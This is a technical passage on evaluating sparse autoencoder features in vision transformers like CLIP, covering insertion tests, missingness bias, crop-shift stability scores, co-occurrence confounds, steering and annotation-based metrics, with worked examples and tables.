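An insertion test starts with a blank image and a ranking of the original image's patches. The tester restores the patches one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the feature's activation after each step. If the ranking is good, the activation rises early. A deletion test starts with the complete image and blanks the patches in the same order, like the removal tests of heat maps described earlier.

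The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC). If f_k is the activation after k steps of an insertion test and f_N the activation on the whole image of N patches, one can compute it as

AUC = (1/N) Σ_k (f_{k−1} + f_k) / (2 f_N)

with k running from 1 to N. A value near 1 means that the first few patches brought back the whole activation.

In the example with pills, a face and a floor, the AUC depends heavily on how the patches are ranked. The feature fires on the floor token with an activation of 2.2, and we hold the attention weights fixed. Restoring the pills first, then the face, then the floor gives activations of 1.0, 2.2 and 2.2, for an AUC of 0.65. Ranking the patches by the feature's own activation puts the floor first, the face second and the pills last, which gives activations of 0, 0.2 and 2.2, for an AUC of 0.20.

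Insertion tests whether patches are sufficient, meaning that they bring the activation back on their own. Deletion tests whether they are necessary, meaning that the activation disappears without them. The results can differ. In a photograph of two similar boats, either boat may be enough to fully activate a boat feature. Each boat is then sufficient but neither is necessary, so covering one would barely lower the activation. Both results apply only to that image and to the filler the tester used for the blank areas.

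Part of an image can activate a feature more strongly than the whole image does. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they inserted concepts, instead of patches, into a layer of a convolutional network and measured the response of a concept in a later layer. When they ranked the concepts by Integrated Gradients, the response sometimes rose above its normal level, then fell back once they restored the concepts with negative scores. An insertion curve that rises above the normal level is a sign that some of the content not yet inserted suppresses the feature.

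### Results for SAE features in CLIP

Han and colleagues ran insertion tests on features of their Large CLIP model, using rankings from the four attribution methods and a ranking by activation. Across the layers, the attribution rankings restored the activations much faster than the activation ranking did, and AttnLRP had the largest area under the curve. The advantage was modest for features that fire on their evidence. The 2026 follow-up describes the same test more cautiously, saying that the maps "generally" outperform activation ranking, and calls the test a proxy for "attributional sufficiency". Both papers plot the areas without stating them in the text, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

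These tests change the image, so they support a causal claim that the maps alone could not. On average, restoring the patches that AttnLRP ranks highest raises a feature's activation more than restoring the patches where the feature fires. The abstract of the 2025 paper also states that the maps are better at suppressing activations. Testing that would require deleting patches, but the paper's experiments only insert them.

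Activation ranking is the right baseline for criticising the naming routine, because the routine relies on it, but it is a weak baseline for testing the attribution maps. When a feature fires away from its evidence, activation ranking restores the wrong patches first almost by definition. It also leaves most patches unranked, because an SAE sets most activations to exactly zero. A feature might be active at 5 of an image's 256 patches and tie at zero on the other 251. Attribution methods give nearly every patch its own score, so some of their advantage, including the modest one for localised features, may come from ordering patches that the baseline leaves tied.

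A stricter comparison would restore the patches in the order given by a different feature's attribution map for the same image. In a photograph of a dog, many features probably recover once the dog is back, whichever feature's map set the order. If the other feature's map did nearly as well, the test would show that the maps find the main object, but not that they find the evidence for a particular feature. Two other useful baselines would restore the patches in random order or start at the most active token and work outward.

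Averages are also a poor guide to individual features. Suppose 86 percent of features gain 0.02 in AUC and the remaining 14 percent gain 0.30. The mean gain is about 0.06, which is not typical of either group. To assess "Despair" or "Three", one would want that feature's curve for each image.

### When a feature needs two things at once

Many tests change one patch or one object at a time. These tests can miss a conjunction, where a feature activates only when two things appear together. The feature in the pills example behaves this way at a threshold of 2.5, so a tester who inserted the pills and the face separately would see an activation of 0 both times and conclude that neither matters.

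Deleting one object at a time works better here, because removing either the pills or the face takes the activation from 0.7 to 0, which shows that both are necessary. But single deletions can't detect the effect of two boats when either one alone is enough to activate the feature. To distinguish these cases, the tester needs to measure the activation with both objects, with each one alone and with neither.

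It is tempting to reduce the four measurements to one number, the interaction:

interaction = f(both) − f(pills) − f(face) + f(neither)

The interaction is 0.7 at a threshold of 2.5 and 2.2 − 1.0 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.0 at the original threshold of 1, where either object is enough. A positive interaction doesn't prove a conjunction, because any threshold makes the combined effect of two contributions larger than the sum of their separate effects. A study should therefore report the four activations separately.

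An insertion curve for a single image can reveal a conjunction, because the activation stays at zero until the second object appears and then jumps. Averaging over images smooths the jumps away, since they come at different steps. Testing every pair of patches in a 14 by 14 grid would take 19,110 images, and testing all larger combinations would take too many to be practical. Grouping patches into objects makes the number manageable, since pills, face and floor have only eight combinations.

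### Images with missing parts

The main objection to all of these tests, already raised against KernelSHAP, is that images with large parts missing are unlike anything the model saw in training, so its response may depend on the blanks. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, called this effect missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet pictures.

Researchers blacked out squares 16 pixels wide in the input to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its predictions drifted towards a few classes that resemble the pattern of black squares, such as crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle, maze and carton. By the time a quarter of the picture was missing, the predictions had little to do with what remained. They changed quickly even when the least important regions were removed first. Filling the squares with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels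 gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but the blurred regions still carried information, since people could roughly recognise pictures that were blurred all over.

The bias also made a deletion test uninformative. Jain and colleagues scored image regions with LIME, which switches regions on and off at random, and then removed the highest-scoring ones. For ResNet-50, this changed the predictions no faster than removing regions according to random scores. When they repeated LIME with eight different filler colours, its explanations for ResNet-50 agreed with one another hardly more than random explanations would.

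With a vision transformer, the tester can also remove a patch by deleting its token after the model has added the position vectors. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and self-attention works with any number of tokens, so no filler is necessary. Jain and colleagues tested this on a small vision transformer, which mostly kept its original prediction or chose a related class, even with large parts of the picture missing. Removing patches this way also made LIME's explanations clearly better than random ones in the deletion test.

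The method also worked for whole objects. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects each model still recognised. The transformer's list of other objects changed less than ResNet-50's. A feature test requires something similar, since removing a cup should not change how the model represents the table it sits on.

Part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. Even with blacked-out patches instead of dropped tokens, the small transformer was much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) says that one can discard tokens without causing any missingness bias. It illustrates this with images that vision transformers still classify correctly after losing tokens, while ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked versions. These examples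 are consistent with Jain and colleagues' weaker conclusion that dropping tokens substantially reduces the bias, but they don't show that no bias remains.

A blank canvas can still mislead a vision transformer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out patches of medical images for a Base transformer with 16-pixel patches. On brain scans, the model tended to switch from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumor was still visible, even when they spared the central patches where tumors are most likely to be. They measured the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked images with how often it does so on intact ones:

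bias = Σ_c p_masked(c) × log( p_masked(c) / p_intact(c) )

The result is zero if the two sets of frequencies match. Scans vary less than everyday photographs and often contain black areas, which might explain why black patches did more harm here. Sridhar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the images and the design of the model.

They also found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is missing. This is a problem for insertion tests, which start with almost everything missing, because the image is least natural in the early steps that determine whether a ranking gets a high AUC. In a deletion test, the least natural images come at the end, when the feature's activation has usually already fallen sharply if the ranking is good.

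This problem may be worse when the restored patches are scattered. A tester who follows an attribution map that highlights one object restores a compact region, while one who follows the activation ranking of a scattered feature restores isolated squares, similar to the patterns that ResNet-50 classified as crosswords. Some of the difference in results between the two rankings could come from the shape of the restored area. A tester could check this by restoring an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image.

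All of these measurements of missingness bias are of predicted classes rather than SAE features, and they come from small transformers trained on labels and one fine-tuned on medical images. We therefore don't know how much the same problem affects CLIP's features. A simple first check would be to compare how often each feature fires on a blank canvas and on randomly masked images with how often it fires on intact ones. The random masks that Fel and colleagues used for their "Elsewhere" features need the same check.

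### Dropping tokens changes the attention

Dropping tokens avoids the strange filler, but a feature test has to keep the token where the feature's activation is measured. An insertion test for "Despair", for example, would have to include the floor token from the start, even though it ranks low.

Dropping a token raises the attention weights of the others, as covering a patch did in the previous section. In the pills example, suppose the floor token stays and the threshold is 2.5. The table compares two ways to remove an object: setting its value to zero while holding attention fixed, and dropping its token.

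| Objects present besides the floor | Attention fixed | Token dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Pills and face | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pills only | 0 | 0.83 |
| Face only | 0 | 0 |

With fixed attention, the feature needs both objects. With dropped tokens, the pills are enough, and removing the face even raises the activation slightly.

In a real photograph of pills without a person, something else would replace the face and draw some attention. Let w be the new patch's share before rescaling, on the scale where the face had 0.4, and let its value along the feature's direction be zero. The weighted sum is then 2 / (0.6 + w), which exceeds 2.5 only if w is below 0.2. The feature therefore fires without the face if the replacement draws less than half the attention the face did. Blanking the patch, dropping its token and replacing it with wallpaper could therefore give different results for the same feature.

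### Other ways to handle the gap

One could retrain the model on images with missing patches, so that such images are no longer unusual. Jain and colleagues removed half of the patches during training, which largely repaired ResNet-50 but made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens. However, results from the retrained model may not carry over to the original. The problem is worse for SAE features, because retraining changes the tokens. The old dictionary may no longer fit them, and a feature such as "despair" might not exist in the new model.

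Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its output. They learn a matrix W and an offset b such that, if y is the model's vector of class scores for the masked image, Wy + b reproduces its prediction for the intact one. They fit a separate correction for each proportion of missing patches. This method often reduced the bias more than retraining or using a version of the transformer that ignores masked patches. Filling the missing patches with an average value gave inconsistent results.

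This kind of correction would do little for a feature test. It can only rescale and shift a single activation, so it wouldn't change which of two equally large groups of patches restores more of that activation. It is also designed to reproduce the intact image's result. If the missing patches contained the evidence, the activation should fall, and a correction that raised it again would hide the drop the test is meant to detect.

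Inpainting uses a second model to fill the gap with realistic content. This addresses the objection most directly because the result can look like an ordinary photograph, but Sridhar and colleagues warn that such methods can add artifacts of their own. The second model also guesses the missing content from the surroundings. If someone tests a boat feature by cutting a boat out of a harbour scene, the model may well put another boat there, and the feature would stay active. The tester therefore has to look at the edited images before trusting the numbers. Replacing an object by hand with a chosen alternative gives more control, but far fewer images can be edited this way.

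Each method fails in its own way, so agreement among several is stronger evidence than a good result from one. If the "Despair" feature stops activating whether someone blacks out the pills, drops their tokens or paints floor over them, the black squares are no longer a plausible explanation for the change.

### Shifting the crop

Ro and colleagues avoid using images with missing patches. They compare two almost identical crops of one picture and check whether a feature fires in the same place in both.

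For a model that takes a p by p grid of patches, each n pixels on a side, the procedure first resizes the image to (p + 1)n pixels on each side. It then takes two crops of pn by pn pixels, one at the top left and the other exactly one patch further right and down. For CLIP's Base model with 16-pixel patches, p is 14 and the resized image measures 240 by 240 pixels. The crops share a 13 by 13 grid of patches with identical pixels. The only differences between the crops are the position vectors of the shared patches and the 27 patches along the edges of each crop that the other doesn't contain.

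Ro and colleagues first applied this to the class token's attention in the final layer, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They separated the attention to high-norm tokens from the attention to other tokens and used the earth mover's distance to measure how far each pattern moved between the two crops. This distance is the least work needed to turn one pattern into the other, where work is the amount of attention moved multiplied by the distance it moves. Since each pattern adds up to 1, the result is an average distance in patches.

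| Model | High-norm tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Base, 16-pixel patches | 5.39 | 2.50 |
| CLIP Large, 14-pixel patches | 4.41 | 1.33 |
| CLIP Large, 336-pixel images | 5.18 | 1.49 |
| DINOv2 Base | 6.96 | 0.61 |
| DeiT-III Base | 5.97 | 0.38 |
| SigLIP2 Base (trained on images and text) | 7.18 | 3.75 |

The pixels in the shared area are the same, so a patch's content can't by itself determine whether its token becomes a high-norm token. The size of the gap calls for some caution, because when attention is concentrated on a few high-norm tokens, moving one of them moves a large share of the attention. Attention spread over 200 ordinary tokens tends to shift less under the same disturbance. Results also varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 3.35 and 1.20 for the Large model with 14-pixel patches.

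### The Contextual Dependency Score

The same idea gives a score for each SAE feature, which Ro and colleagues call the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS). They compute it in four steps:

1. Find the five images that activate the feature most.
2. Cut each image into the two shifted crops.
3. Run both crops through the model and the SAE, and keep the feature's activations in the shared area. This gives two activation maps, M₁ and M₂.
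4. Scale each map to add up to 1, take the earth mover's distance between the two, divide it by the diagonal of the shared grid, and average over the five images.

As a formula, with s for the shift in patches (here 1) and N(M) for a map scaled to add up to 1:

CDS = (1/5) Σ_images EMD(N(M₁), N(M₂)) / ((p − s)√2)

For the Base model, the diagonal is 13√2, or about 18.4 patches. If half of a feature's activation moves six patches away and the rest stays in place, the earth mover's distance is 3 patches, so the score for that image is 3/18.4, or about 0.16.

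Histograms of the scores showed one large peak of stable features at low values and smaller peaks at higher values. For each model, Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the large peak and the smaller ones, and called the features below it local and the features above it global.

| CLIP model | Dividing line | As a distance | Features above the line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 0.14 | 2.6 patches | 7,247 of 24,576 | 29% |
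| Large, 14-pixel patches | 0.20 | 4.2 patches | 4,881 of 32,768 | 15% |
| Large, 336-pixel images | 0.13 | 4.2 patches | 10,445 of 32,768 | 32% |

The 15 percent for the Large model is close to the 14 percent that Han and colleagues counted at layer 22, but this is probably a coincidence. Han and colleagues used an open reproduction of CLIP and compared activations with attribution maps by eye, while Ro and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP and measured movement in the final layer. The share was about twice as high in the other two models.

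The shares also depend on the threshold, which Ro and colleagues set from the histograms. Each feature's score is an average over only five images, so a single image can push a feature above the threshold. For example, if four images score 0.05 and one scores 0.60, the average is 0.16, which is above the threshold for the Base model.

The more basic limitation is that the CDS measures whether an activation's location is stable, not where the evidence lies or how large an area it covers. An "Elsewhere" feature would probably get a low score, because a shift of one patch leaves both the rabbit and its surroundings where they were. The feature would count as local even though the rabbit is what makes it fire on the grass. A feature that responds to one small object but fires on a high-norm token could get a high score, because the token moves. The score would be right that the feature's location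 is unreliable, but calling the feature global would wrongly imply that its evidence covers a large area.

High scores mostly seem to reflect high-norm tokens. In the Base model, the unstable features had an average activation of 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on other tokens, while the stable features averaged 10.4 and 31.5. A high score is therefore a good warning that the bright patch in an activation map may be arbitrary.

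The CDS also takes little enough compute to run on a whole dictionary. With the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, finding the top images and running both crops takes at most 150,000 forward passes for all features together. A patch-by-patch insertion test on five images of 196 patches takes 980 passes for a single feature, or about 24 million for the Base model's dictionary. A researcher could use the CDS to discard the least trustworthy maps and run insertion tests only on features that matter to a conclusion, including some with low scores.

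### Removing stable and unstable features

To find out what the two groups contain, Ro and colleagues subtracted each group's contribution from CLIP's patch tokens and trained new linear classifiers on what was left. As described earlier, segmentation depended mainly on the stable features. The table shows results for two other tasks: naming the ImageNet class from the average of all patch tokens, and estimating how far away each pixel is in indoor scenes.

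| Task and CLIP model | All features | Without unstable features | Without stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (% correct), Base | 74.82 | 75.54 | 64.86 |
| ImageNet (% correct), Large | 80.82 | 81.28 | 78.30 |
| ImageNet (% correct), Large, 336 pixels | 80.69 | 82.11 | 82.89 |
| Depth error, Base | 0.884 | 0.862 | 0.948 |
| Depth error, Large | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.888 |
| Depth error, Large, 336 pixels | 0.806 | 0.789 | 0.883 |

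Removing the unstable features never hurt performance on these two tasks. For depth, this may be because the classifier also received the class token, which Ro and colleagues left unchanged and which could supply information about the whole scene.

The exception is the Large model with 336-pixel images, where removing stable features raised ImageNet accuracy by more than two points, although it cut the segmentation score from 24.89 to 15.48. Ro and colleagues suggest that unstable features become more useful for classification as models or images get larger. The loss from removing stable features also generally shrank with model size in DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP2, though it did not become a gain.

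The two groups also overlap more in this model. Its stable features fire more strongly on high-norm tokens (89.3 on average) than on other tokens (50.9), the opposite of the pattern in the other two CLIP models. Ro and colleagues think the model has learned stable features for plain background, where high-norm tokens tend to appear. If so, removing the stable features also removes a lot of background, which could make the object easier to classify.

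Removing either group raised this model's accuracy, so a gain can't mean that the removed features held no information about the class. Subtracting features may make the rest easier for a linear classifier to use. After one group is removed, the remainder includes both the other group and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which was between 10 and 18 percent of the variance in the three CLIP models. Every accuracy comes from a newly trained classifier, so the results describe what information can be extracted from the altered tokens. CLIP's own matching of images to captions might depend on the two groups quite differently.

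## Telling apart things that appear together in images

Self-attention can move a feature's activation away from its evidence, but even when an attribution map picks out the right region, several things that appear together could be activating the feature. A bird's wing has a colour, a texture and a shape in the same patches, and the branch under the bird also appears in many of the same images. To find out which of these activates the feature, a researcher needs images that contain some of them without the others, or a way to change one while keeping the rest the same.

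### Birds and branches

Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs, and 1,000 of them show a bird, a branch or both. Nearly all of those 1,000 show both. The table shows how many photographs would activate each of four possible features.

| Photographs showing | Number | Bird feature | Branch feature | Feature for either | Feature that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and branch | 960 | 960 | 960 | 960 | 960 |
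| Bird, no branch | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Branch, no bird | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Neither | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The branch feature fires on 980 photographs, and 98 percent of them contain a bird. If the bird makes no difference to how strongly the feature fires, the chance that the top five images all contain one is about 0.98⁵, or 90 percent. The top 50 would include about one branch without a bird, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

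Scores computed over the whole collection have the same weakness. The label "bird" correctly predicts whether the branch feature fires for 9,960 of the 10,000 photographs. It is wrong for the other 40, which are the only ones that show a bird without a branch or a branch without a bird. Those 40 photographs are enough to tell all four features apart, but someone has to suspect that the branch matters before looking for them.

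A feature's strongest activations can also show only part of what it responds to. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one feature for which an image generator produced pictures at increasing activation levels. At the lower levels, the pictures showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a clear ball. At the highest levels, they consistently showed a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the top images would name the feature "tennis ball" and miss the court. This is one illustrative case with generated images, but it is a good reason to look at moderate activations too.

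The model itself can learn to treat things that appear together as interchangeable. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's predictions over images with the same kind of background. With railway tracks in the background, CLIP strongly favoured "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the object in the image was unrelated to trains. This is probably because its training images often show tracks and trains together. The finding concerns predictions, not individual features, but it suggests that a CLIP feature that seems to detect trains might respond to tracks instead.

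### Steering a feature into a blank image

One way to avoid misleading example images is to do without them. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used vision-language models, in which a language model reads the tokens of an image encoder. They gave the encoder a plain white image and steered it by adding one feature's direction d_k to every token in a chosen layer:

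h_i ← h_i + α d_k for every token i

The constant α sets the strength of the change. They then asked the language model to describe the image. Since a white image contains no birds or branches, the description can't come from the background of an example photograph.

They compared this with the usual method, in which the language model sees the five images with the highest average activation. One version of the usual method masked every patch where the feature was inactive. The other marked the active patches with a green heat map and left the rest of the image visible. A hybrid method both showed the five images and added the feature's direction. The tests used the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, with 8,192 SAE features each.

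For one feature, the top images led to a description of a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. Steering led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with small dark berries, and the hybrid method led to a description of a flowering branch. Ferrando and colleagues call the kind of error in the first description contextual bias.

To check for a pattern, the researchers selected the 300 features whose steering and top-image explanations differed most in one quality score. Gemma 3 sorted the explanations into "background", "animal" and "other". The table shows how many explanations each method changed from background to animal.

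| Model and display | Steering | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, heat maps | 0 | 125 | 116 |
| Gemma 3, masks | 0 | 23 | 12 |
| InternVL3, heat maps | 0 | 125 | 117 |
| InternVL3, masks | 0 | 19 | 13 |

The paper reports 125 features for both Gemma 3 and InternVL3, but gives this as 47.7 percent for Gemma 3 and 41.7 percent for InternVL3. Since 125 out of 300 is 41.7 percent, either the percentage or the count for Gemma 3 is a misprint. If the count is wrong, it should be 143, and the drop to 116 with the hybrid would be 27 features instead of 9.

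Steering's scores of zero are less impressive than they look. The count appears to start from features that steering had labelled as background, which would make a score of zero almost inevitable.

The counts also don't measure how common contextual bias is, because Ferrando and colleagues chose these features for their disagreement. The 125 features make up 1.6 percent of the 7,690 features in Gemma 3's middle layer that were ever active. The true rate could be much higher, since nobody sorted the other features, or lower if some of the animal labels are correct.

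That last possibility is realistic because of the score used to select the features. A segmentation model marks the part of each image that fits the feature's explanation, and the score is the intersection over union (IoU) of this part and the patches where the feature fires. Like Chiaburu and colleagues' square-by-square score, it is higher for labels that describe where a feature fires. Fel and colleagues' "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits would score high for "background" and low for "rabbit", although hiding the rabbit is what lowers its activation. Some of the 125 features could be of this kind, and Ferrando and colleagues don't report removing the animals to see whether the activation falls.

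Steering is an intervention, so it supports a causal claim about how the added direction affects the language model's description. It doesn't show what a photograph must contain for the feature to activate.

### Which explanations predict activation

Another test in the same paper comes closer to answering that question. Ferrando and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures from each explanation, then measured whether those pictures activated the feature. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random ImageNet picture does, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

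| Explanation method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images, masks | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heat maps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, masks | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid, heat maps | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone scored lowest in both models. In a later layer of Gemma 3, it scored almost as high as masked top images (0.773 against 0.782) but well below heat maps (0.857).

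However, the test can miss contextual bias. If a branch feature is labeled "a bird perched on a branch", the generator draws a branch along with the bird, the feature fires, and the wrong label gets a good score. This may help explain why heat maps produced both the highest AUROC scores and by far the most animal labels. Using pictures of birds in flight and of branches without birds would make the test stricter.

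The hybrid had the best AUROC scores, but with heat maps it still gave 116 and 117 animal labels. Switching from heat maps to masks, without steering, reduced the number much more, to 23 and 19. But masks can't separate two properties in the same patch, and for a non-localized feature they would cover the evidence and leave the wrong patches visible.

The language model can also add content of its own. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the largest version of Gemma 3 the white image without steering, it described a stylized bird in flight, while the two smaller versions correctly described a blank white picture. To check that the explanations produced by steering depend on the feature, the researchers repeated the procedure for 1,000 features using random directions of the same length. The AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439, and shuffled feature directions did about as badly. The explanations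 therefore depend on the direction on average, but the largest model may still have added the bird itself when it labels an individual feature "bird".

Steering is probably most useful as a check on labels from top images. Those labels scored better on generated pictures when steering produced a similar description. Steering takes only one forward pass per feature and requires no image collection, so a researcher could run it on a whole dictionary and look more closely at the features where the two labels disagree.

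### Redrawing the image after changing a feature

A language model's description may be too coarse for features that differ in subtle ways, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the altered tokens back into a picture instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the patches where the feature is most active, taking the smallest set that holds 80 percent of its total activation (and at least four patches).
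2. Multiply the feature's activation in those patches by a factor γ.
3. Pass the tokens through the encoder's last layer, then through a decoder, which is a separate network that rebuilds images from tokens.
4. Compare the pictures for different values of γ.

If z_pk is the activation of feature k at patch p, the second step changes the token to

h′_p = h_p + (γ − 1) z_pk d_k

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, setting it to 1 leaves the token unchanged, and larger values amplify the feature. The formula adds only the change to the original token, so it doesn't introduce the SAE's reconstruction errors.

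In one example, images with high and low activation suggested that a feature responded to pale tail feathers, but it might also have responded to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. When Gu and colleagues amplified the feature, the tail in the redrawn picture became whiter, which favours colour over pose as the explanation.

They tested whether such pictures help by asking GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, to predict activations. For each of 1,000 features, the model received some evidence and then five pairs of new photographs. The photographs in each pair were very similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees, and the model had to pick the one with the higher activation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for features of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs.

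| Evidence shown | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and redrawn pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The redrawn pictures raised accuracy by one to two points on the three specialised datasets and lowered it on ImageNet. With SigLIP 2, they gave small gains on all four datasets. Each percentage comes from 5,000 pairs, so its standard error is about 0.6 points, and a single one-point gain is weak evidence. Adding the redrawn pictures to the top and low-activation images helped in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, which is more convincing.

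Ordinary photographs with low activation helped much more on NABirds, adding 6.7 points, but they added only 2.2 points on ImageNet. The example with birds and branches suggests a reason. In a collection of bird photographs, an image with low activation still shows a bird, so comparing it with the top images isolates a detail of the bird. In ImageNet, an image with low activation may show a bus, which differs from the top images in nearly every way.

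Describing the evidence in words also loses information. In a smaller test with 200 NABirds features, the language model was right 72.9 percent of the time when it saw all three kinds of image and 67.1 percent of the time when it saw a one-sentence description based on them instead. Some errors in feature labels may therefore arise because the labels are short, even when the person or model writing them has looked at the right evidence.

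This experiment also casts doubt on IoU as a measure of fine distinctions. On NABirds, IoU scores stayed between 0.232 and 0.248 whichever evidence the descriptions came from, but prediction accuracy varied considerably.

### Does the redrawn picture activate the feature?

A redrawn picture is evidence of what a feature responds to only if the feature responds to that picture. Gu and colleagues checked this by running the pictures through the encoder and the SAE again. For features of patch tokens, the activation moved in the intended direction in 64.4 percent of interventions, rising when the feature had been amplified and falling when it had been weakened. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to limitations of current SAEs and decoders.

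The decoder could also reintroduce the original problem. It has learned to rebuild natural images, in which branches often appear with birds. If a researcher amplified a branch feature, the decoder might therefore add something bird-like, and the two would again appear together.

The decoder takes only patch tokens, so it can't be used directly on class-token features. Gu and colleagues therefore used gradients to find patch features that influence a class-token feature, then changed the patch tokens along a combination of those features' directions. The class-token feature's activation changed in the intended direction in 87.0 percent of cases.

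At one strength, following the raw gradient instead raised the target feature's activation by 342.5 inside the network, but after the picture was decoded and re-encoded, the activation was 18.5 lower than before. A combination of 256 patch features, with a change of the same initial size, raised the activation by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after decoding and re-encoding. A feature's activation can therefore rise sharply inside the network even when the decoded picture contains nothing that would activate it.

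The method has barely been tested on features that activate away from their evidence. The prediction experiment left out every feature with more than 20 percent of its activation on the background, which would exclude most "Elsewhere" features. The method also edits only the most active patches, so if "Despair" peaks on the floor, it would repaint the floor and leave the pills in the photograph unchanged.

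Gu and colleagues found one such feature when they broke down three class-token features for birds. In all three, the largest contribution came from a patch feature they identify with Fel and colleagues' "Elsewhere" concept. Its map looked dark on the bird only because activation was weaker there than on the background. Changing the feature altered nearly the whole redrawn image, so the changes didn't isolate any particular property.

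### Features and human annotations

Datasets in which people have marked what each image contains make it possible to test labels on a large scale. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE features to 312 bird attributes in CUB and 80 kinds of object in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. For each annotation, they looked for the feature, or small group of features, with the highest F1 score:

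F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of images where the feature fires and the annotation applies, FP the number where only the feature fires, and FN the number where only the annotation applies. In the invented collection, the branch feature scores 1,920/1,960, or 0.98, for the annotation "bird", so an annotation can match a feature almost perfectly and still be the wrong label for it.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests dictionary features on six image datasets by how well they separate each category from all the others. A feature could also score well on such a test by responding to something that often appears with the category. If most pictures of one dish show it on a wooden board, a feature for wooden boards might separate that dish well from the others.

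Klotz and colleagues found a real example in COCO. The four top images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one contained no visible ball. They concluded that the feature had mixed up the ball with the tennis context. The generated tennis pictures were similar, except that the strongest activations in them occurred with the ball.

To catch such errors, they built pairs of images that differ in one annotated respect. An image-editing model either removed an object from a COCO photograph and left the other objects in place, or changed one attribute of a bird, for example by turning a solid breast pattern into a spotted one. After a classifier and people checked the pairs, 2,534 COCO pairs and 2,933 bird pairs remained.

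Their score, called TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features switch on and off with the change:

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change when an attribute appears, counting +1 if the matched features switch on and −1 if they switch off. Δ_rem is the same average when an attribute disappears. The COCO edits only remove objects, so Δ_add is zero for that dataset. If someone removes the birds from photographs of birds on branches, a bird feature switches off every time and scores 1. The branch feature stays on and scores 0, despite its F1 of 0.98.

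The two measures sometimes gave conflicting results. With one SAE design trained on CLIP's representations of CUB, the F1 match improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the best matches overall showed almost no correlation with the TAPAScore when groups of features could match an annotation, and a negative correlation when only single features could. On CUB, the correlation was positive. A good statistical match can therefore help find candidate features, but it can't replace the edited pairs.

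Changing one attribute of a photograph without affecting the rest is difficult. In a blind recheck, people rejected 10.7 percent of bird pairs that the classifier had accepted. Features matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed also switched on or off in 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. The switching could come from flawed edits, features with several meanings, or incorrect matches between features and attributes.

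The annotations also limit which labels the method can find. If nobody has annotated tennis courts, the edited pairs can show that "sports ball" is wrong, but the method can't replace it with "tennis court". Annotations can also be too specific. For the label "orange upperparts", three of the four top images showed birds with orange on the underparts, so the feature seems to respond to orange anywhere on the bird.

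All these features came from the class token, so the experiments can show that a ball matters but not whether a patch feature would activate on the ball or on the court around it.

Klotz and colleagues also tested the monosemanticity score, which rates a feature by the similarity of the images that strongly activate it. When they replaced a trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activations, the average score over all features changed little, while their own two measures dropped clearly. The monosemanticity score wasn't designed to rate whole dictionaries, but the result is another reason not to treat similar top images as proof that a feature has one clear meaning.

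### One concept split across several features

An SAE sometimes splits a single visual concept across several features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) shows maps in which a feature for grass or a staircase leaves holes inside the region it should cover, because other features account for the missing patches. Researchers may then label a feature too narrowly. If a general bird feature fires only on the wings because other features account for the head and body, a researcher will probably call it "wing".

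Mencattini and colleagues trace part of the problem to the SAE's training loss, which treats every patch separately. Shuffling the patches of an image would leave the loss unchanged, so training doesn't favor a feature that covers one connected region over one that covers scattered pieces.

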